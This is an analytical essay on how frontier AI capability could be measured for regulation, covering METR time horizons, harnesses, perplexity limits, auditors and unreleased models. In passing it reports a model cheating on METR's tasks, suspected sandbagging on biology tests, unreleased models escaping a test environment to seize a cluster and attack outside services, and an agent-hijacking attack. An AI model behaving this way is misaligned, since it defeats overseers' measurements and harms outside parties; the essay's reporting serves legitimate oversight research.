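METR measures capability in hours of human work. It gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long skilled people need for each, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The curve is S-shaped like Epoch's, but uses human time instead of difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions that this figure does not mean the model can run unattended for that long.

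Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but the estimates are imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the top is nearly five times the bottom. Two models would have to be far apart to be ranked with confidence.

In June 2026 the imprecision became much worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and classed some of its attempts as cheating. The result depends on how those attempts are treated.

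| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

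How cheating is counted changes Sol's rank as well as its score. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, puts it far above both. The right treatment depends on the purpose. A customer who wants the work done properly would count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about what the model could do has some reason not to, since finding a way around a test can take skill.

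METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the leading models have reached that point. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be about ten times GPT-5's, but METR's current tasks could not confirm this. Time horizons can therefore show that a model is no longer near the frontier, but they can't rank the leading models.

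### Harnesses and effort settings

Even with a fixed set of tasks and no cheating, a model's score depends on the harness, the software that passes it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) says the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low results. The official harness did not keep the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's own harness did, and it also used compaction, which condenses a long session so that the model can keep working. With both settings on, Sol's score tripled.

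ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 on the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its maximum-effort score on the Standard harness.

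The widely reported comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, sets Astra's score with the adapter against Sol's score on the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so it leads Sol either way, but by a smaller margin, and a frontier-relative rule depends on the size of that margin. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from both harnesses, so a regulator who used it would have to specify which one counts. The standard harness is better for comparing developers because it treats their models alike, but the adapter is closer to full elicitation, which is what someone worried about danger would want to know.

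Effort settings cause a similar problem, and more recently they have determined which model leads. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes an Intelligence Index that developers often cite. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, which Fable achieved at maximum effort. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that the leading models all tie at 62 at the next setting down, called xhigh. The index therefore has a single leader only if a regulator accepts the maximum setting, which Mowshowitz considers unreasonably expensive for normal use.

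OpenAI reached a different ranking with a different test, Agents' Last Exam, which covers multistep professional work. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) found that Astra ran at the xhigh setting and Fable at maximum. It also found that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

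The nine missing tasks probably don't explain the gap. If every task counts equally, Fable would have had to score about 75 points above its own average on them to make up 5.5 points over the full set. The difference in effort should, if anything, have favoured Fable. So Astra's lead on this test looks real, but OpenAI chose which tests to include in its announcement.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

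Laws about frontier AI mostly aim to prevent severe harm, and the model that is best at spreadsheets may not be the best at building weapons. Developers therefore test for particular dangers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in one of them if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI weighs several tests and then uses judgement to assign one of very few possible levels.

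Risk levels are a coarse way to rank models. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI classed both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for self-improvement. Yet OpenAI found that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark. A rule based on the self-improvement level would therefore separate two models that a rule based on this benchmark would hardly distinguish.

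The underlying tests are more fine-grained, but they don't always agree on which model is best. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the best model in the world on individual cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. But it seemed slightly worse at carrying out a whole attack than Anthropic's Mythos, which was then unreleased. If a statute had referred to "the most capable model in cybersecurity", the phrase could have meant either model.

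A newer model can also rank below its predecessor. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the biology tests for the High level, and slightly better overall on those for Critical. He suspects that the model may have recognised the tests, and worries about sandbagging. If the regression is genuine, a frontier defined by the High tests would not have moved when GPT-6.2 came out, even though scores on most general benchmarks improved.

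Scores also depend on which version of a model the testers use. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and only vetted users can access Mythos. A cyber test of Fable with its safeguards on would partly measure how often it refuses. The score without refusals is the relevant one for a rule about what a stolen or misused model could do.

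### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Test scores depend on tasks, harnesses, effort and refusals. Perplexity doesn't depend on any of these because it measures the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before the developer teaches it to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. In a November 2026 OpenAI post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick and disclosed OpenAI's own figures. Developers normally guard such data as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

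A base model reads text one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, the loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the log-perplexity that OpenAI reports is the loss itself. Lower is better, so a rule would have to reverse its inequality. The third column below converts the reported values, assuming that they are in nats, into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

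| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Capability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. He thinks benchmarks soon stop being useful, whereas perplexity has stayed informative throughout. Running GPT-2 on today's tests would reveal little, and GPT-4 largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's time. He also expects AI to take over more of the research on pretraining. OpenAI had been posing open mathematics problems to its models for more than a year when the 0.76 model began producing groundbreaking results in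 quick succession. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, faster than work on alignment and monitoring could absorb.

He therefore wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS noted that he set no first limit and no date. The limits would be fixed, so a rival's progress would not move them. The same measurements could also be used to locate F, if companies could compare them.

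Pachocki himself named four weaknesses: scores are hard to compare between companies, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, it misses advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. The replies mostly focus on the difficulty of comparing scores and the advances perplexity misses. They also point out that developers could game the metric, which he did not mention.

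### Comparing perplexity between developers

Developers split text into tokens differently, and a model that makes more, shorter predictions will have a lower loss on each. Suppose one company's tokens average 4.0 bytes and its model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token. Another company's tokens average 3.2 bytes and its model has a loss of 0.64. The second model looks far better, but

0.80 / 4.0 = 0.64 / 3.2 = 0.20 nats per byte

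and the two models predict the text equally well. Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, which gives the per-byte figure a direct meaning. Either model could in principle shrink the text to about 3.6% of its original size.

Under a limit of 0.70 nats per token, the second company would already be in violation, while the first could keep improving until it reached 0.175 nats per byte. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, thinks that in reality Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look significantly closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy.

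*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* adjusts for different tokenizers by raising model B's perplexity to the power n_B / n_A, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of tokens into which the two tokenizers split the same text. This multiplies B's loss per token by the same ratio. In the example, the ratio is 1.25 and 0.64 × 1.25 is 0.80, so the adjusted scores match. An auditor would need only the total loss and the length of the text. OpenAI's published series may need this adjustment too. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the series does not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token in the new tokenizer covers more text, the loss per token would rise and hide some of the improvement.

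Scores converted to bytes still depend on the choice of text. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on its results most, but he concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Other companies presumably cannot run their models on this private code, and even if they could, OpenAI's models might have an advantage if they were trained on similar code. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (2023) argues for measuring perplexity over many domains instead of a single mix. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's held-out sample is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts.

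A neutral body could solve much of this by assembling its own test text and keeping it secret. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could do this fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project, 2026). I expect the hardest part would be keeping the text out of everyone's training data.

 

### What perplexity misses, and how a developer could game it

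Reasoning training made models far more capable without improving their perplexity. Mowshowitz sees little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-5, released between those two, scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. If developers had agreed in 2023 to train nothing with much better perplexity than GPT-4, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of that gain. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity tracks the most recent progress better.

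Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite a perplexity cap. They would want other limits alongside the cap.

Distances between losses are hard to interpret because the lowest possible loss, or floor, is unknown. It is above zero because some of the text is unpredictable. If the floor on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.50, the same step would remove 23%. Pachocki expects ever smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so a fixed distance d in nats would mean a growing difference in capability. Loss also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at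 particular values.

Perplexity is easy to game in principle. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet could still be extremely capable. More subtly, a company could have its model put 10% of its probability at every step on a dummy token that the company's software ignores. The loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a company whose model had a loss of 0.70 would report 0.805, though the model would be just as capable. Auditors who read the training code should catch this. Larsen and colleagues worry more about ambiguous cases, such as a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once, changes its tokenizer in strange ways or adds data that worsens perplexity and is hard to counteract.

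Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would surely be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could sabotage its score on a given dataset, but thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game. He may be right, at least about benchmarks, where a company can get a low score just by using a poor harness.

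Stein-Perlman also objects to limiting models instead of research. A company under a perplexity cap could keep discovering better algorithms, and the cap would collapse quickly if a competitor stole them. He prefers caps on the compute that companies may use. Larsen and colleagues share this concern, but note that similar unused discoveries would build up under almost any way of slowing AI. They favour the proposal even as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's post does not arrange for one.

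Other reactions were similarly divided. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said the companies' scores are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz wants every developer to publish its figures, even if they are not comparable at first, because he cares most about the trend within each company's models. That trend would be enough to show a developer speeding up, but a frontier-relative rule would need scores that are comparable between companies from its first day.

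## Who measures, and what they can see

Someone has to run the same tests on several companies' models, including unreleased ones, to get comparable scores. A rule of the form C ≥ F − d needs two such scores, C and F. A developer knows its own C better than anyone else, but it cannot know F if a competitor is keeping a stronger model secret.

| Who measures | Access to unreleased models | Power to compel access | Speed of reporting | Who pays |
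|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete for their own, none for rivals' | None | Immediate, but they choose what to publish | The developers |
| Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis | Only if a developer offers it | None | Usually soon after a public release | Epoch is a nonprofit, Artificial Analysis a company |
| METR | Whatever each developer agrees to | None | A week after an 11-week review of Anthropic | Donors, while developers supply access and tokens |
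| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Early versions, under voluntary agreements | None | Partly up to the developer | Their governments |
| European AI Office | On demand, at least for models sold in the EU | Yes, since August 2026 | No fixed schedule | The EU |

### Developers and the public rankings

Developers run the most tests and see the results first. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. METR compared it with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic may not have meant to mislead anyone, since companies also leave things out of public documents to protect trade secrets. But a regulator who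 relied on the public report would have underestimated how much Anthropic's AI development was accelerating.

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis have less reason than developers to skew the results, although developers can still fund such groups. OpenAI, for example, commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. The main limitation of both groups is that they mostly test models that customers can already use. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that as of August 2026 Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI progress.

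METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it data on training, compute and the results of unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had earlier put the figure at 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it added unreleased models.

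The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October, so METR learned of the newest one within about two months after its training ended. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the hidden models change how Anthropic's progress looks. From the public models alone, one could argue that it jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

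The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval. Hidden models can't explain most of the gap between METR's finding and Epoch's, because Anthropic's index showed a speed-up of 1.7 without them. That index draws mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and METR warns that it measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch follows the whole industry, whereas METR was looking at one company. So METR clearly learned things from inside access that outsiders could not have known, but a regulator couldn't use the difference between METR's figure and Epoch's to work out how far ahead the true frontier is.

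### METR's access, one agreement at a time

METR has no legal right to see anything, and its access has varied by company and agreement. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work as informal pilots, for which developers provided some non-public access and compute credits. It quotes an assessment of GPT-4 in which ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) before it could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

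METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol when it tried to measure the model's time horizon in June 2026. It had the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had final approval over the post it published.

The next month, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. OpenAI first allowed them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that they "had to heavily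 delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

The team published its findings in August, which is fast for an investigation of this kind. But it was studying how the agents behaved, and six days would hardly have been enough to rank the models as well. METR had much longer at Anthropic, 11 weeks.

KSL reports that METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, but developers give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. So it isn't short of money, and no developer can threaten its budget, but a developer can still deny it the access that its most important work depends on.

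### Government institutes

The British and American institutes also depend on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company was among the first to sign them. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year, in areas such as hacking and chemical and biological weapons. It also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Its staff later found two new security flaws in the product, which at first looked useless because of OpenAI's defences. They combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

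Access before release can start fairly early. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the two governments' institutes and several private evaluators had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during development) as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI reported their findings in its own documentation "where possible and relevant", so readers who rely on that documentation see only the findings OpenAI chose to include.

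Government institutes have one advantage over a company's own testers because several rival companies give them access to their models. In 2026, the UK institute compared GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's still-unreleased Mythos on simulated cyberattacks. A frontier-relative rule needs this kind of comparison. But the institute could make it only because both companies cooperated, and a developer with an extraordinary model and a reason to hide it could refuse.

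IFP thinks American policymakers are poorly equipped to measure the pace of AI research and wants Congress to give the Center at least $84 million a year. METR's donors committed nearly that much in six months, though METR may spend it over several years. IFP also wants the Center to advise senior officials directly. The AI Futures Project goes further and wants the government to build its own capacity to measure frontier models, using some private benchmarks that companies can't prepare for. Auditors would see the results for internal models, and outside organisations might run the tests.

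### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is the only candidate that can demand access by law. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) or other technical means, which can include the source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

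The Commission could not send binding requests before 2 August 2026, when these enforcement powers began, a year after the duties they enforce. The scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangerous models but cannot itself compel a developer. It can ask the Commission to send a request, and its members can serve as the appointed experts.

This is a stronger position than METR's or the British institute's, but the powers concern models that providers place on the European market. It is much less clear what the Office can demand about a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California. If Alder's competitor keeps its 163-point model there, the Office could demand Alder and all its documentation and still calculate F from the wrong model. The Office also doesn't have to publish a ranking, so the other developers might never see an accurate comparison.

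### Embedded evaluators

Under all of these arrangements, outside assessors have to ask for particular things, whereas embedded evaluators are supposed to be able to look around. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposes that each frontier company give a team of outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help to assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Amodei compares this with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

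Embedded evaluators are the first of three steps Amodei proposes. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. In the third, governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to making any such commitment verifiable. He does not list measuring capability among their jobs, although it is hard to see how anyone could verify a limit on the pace of progress without measuring capability.

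Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. METR will publish its assessments.

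Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact details. Only the top tier has access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator known to be in it. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

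Six people is a small team for a company of this size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison with banking is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and procedures that have been examined for decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is a vendor commenting on a press release, but METR's experience at OpenAI, where three people handed much of the reading to AI agents, suggests that his concern is reasonable.

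OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with much narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the company's controls and whether anyone would notice.
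- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A broader review of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further negotiation.
- Transluce, another research group, has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment after training, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027.
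- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI restricts which employees they may speak to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main job in Amodei's proposal. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, includes OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors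 can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

For now, one company gives one team something close to the access Amodei described. Employee-like access at OpenAI has been promised but not yet provided. The rest of the industry is not yet required to give such access, though Amodei included a requirement in his November outline for legislation.

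The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that leading American developers signed in September 2026, may not fill the gap. Anthropic says it pledged under the Accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor of safety controls would probably look at capability scores, because the protection a model needs depends on what it can do. But neither description requires the auditor to measure capability or to compare one company's models with another's, so a company could pass its audits without outsiders learning whether it had the most capable model.

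### The dispute over publication

An assessor who has seen an unreleased model still needs permission to talk about it. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. CNA cites a person familiar with past dealings with the labs, who said the difficulty is that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and evidence about a model's risks. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

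Anthropic then announced a compromise agreement for embedded evaluators. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and its own practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

METR's November report came from a separate, earlier arrangement. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

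Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, though it is still considering the question.

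McCandlish's argument is about methods, but a frontier-relative rule depends on how capable a model is, not on how its developer built it. A company could disclose a score of 163 and keep every training technique secret. Capability and methods do overlap a little, since rivals can learn from a surprising score that something is possible, and the redactions at Anthropic also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Still, most of the roadmap worry doesn't apply to a single number.

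OpenAI's terms limit what evaluators can publish. Apollo Research may publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. If other evaluators accepted that condition, their reports would leave out the models most likely to be more capable than any public one.

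### Whether knowing a rival's capability raises the risk

A separate argument against publishing the scores themselves comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

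Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the stronger is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking pays whenever es is greater than Δ, so the leader can afford at most

s = Δ / e

or full safety if Δ is at least e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.9 means 10%. Close races are the dangerous ones.

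If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose s = μ / 2e, capped at 1. If each knows only its own, it chooses s = c / (1 + e), also capped at 1. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. More enmity also increases the danger, and so can more teams, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams under two sets of assumptions.

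| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | Milder rivals, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, but no real developer is ignorant of its own model, so the practical choice is between the last two rows. There, publishing raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first column. In the second it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a team that can see it has a comfortable lead stops cutting corners for fear of a close rival. These results give a reason to worry about publishing scores when the leaders are close and hostile, as the American companies may be now, but they don't support secrecy in general.

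The model also includes only the racing teams. It has no government that could act on what it learns, and the teams can't make an agreement and check that the others are keeping it. Most of the case for transparency depends on these missing features. IFP wants companies to publish information about trends and risks in automated AI research because open letters and companies' private studies aren't enough to judge the danger. Under Amodei's plan, companies could agree to slow down only if someone could verify that they had. With verification, a race that looks like the first column could end in an agreement, which the model rules out by assumption.

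METR's report is a small test of whether publishing such findings makes developers race harder. Mowshowitz says it persuaded many people that AI research could automate itself sooner than they had thought, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic has since said it met the threshold, and at the end of November it announced the delay to its next model. The report may not have caused either step, but there is no sign so far that publishing it made anyone race harder.

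As a compromise, embedded evaluators or a government institute could report each company's scores in confidence to the regulator alone, and the regulator would work out F. But applying a frontier-relative rule reveals information about those scores. Suppose the regulator learns that Alder's competitor has an unreleased model at 163 and tells Alder's developer that its duties have ended. The developer knows that Alder scores 150 and that d is 10, so it can infer that somebody has a model above 160. The regulator could keep the secret by leaving Alder's duties in place, but the rule would then follow the public frontier.

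## Models that companies have not released

The wider the gap between the public frontier and the true one, the more it matters if a rule follows the public one. During 2026, companies, their employees and outside testers all revealed information about models that ordinary customers could not use, and the dates allow a rough estimate of the gap.

The gap between hidden and public models is easiest to measure in time. If a hidden model reaches some level in March, and the first public model from any developer to match it comes out in June, the public frontier trailed by three months. Until a public model matches it, the time since the hidden model reached that level is only a minimum estimate of the gap. The estimate also depends on whether the public frontier includes models that have published scores but that nobody outside the company can use.

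### Four cases from 2026

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos and disclosed a big jump in its hacking ability before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had already used the model widely in the later stages of its development, and reported that it made them about four times as productive on average.

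Anthropic has also publicised results from models that it did not name. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an "unreleased research version of Claude" that had raised the proven share of cases that obey the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. In November one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, claimed a full proof on his personal website. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said he had checked the proof on his own computer and seen at least three other verifications.

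Similarly, OpenAI said in September that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. In October it published 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind that claim, as TNW reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

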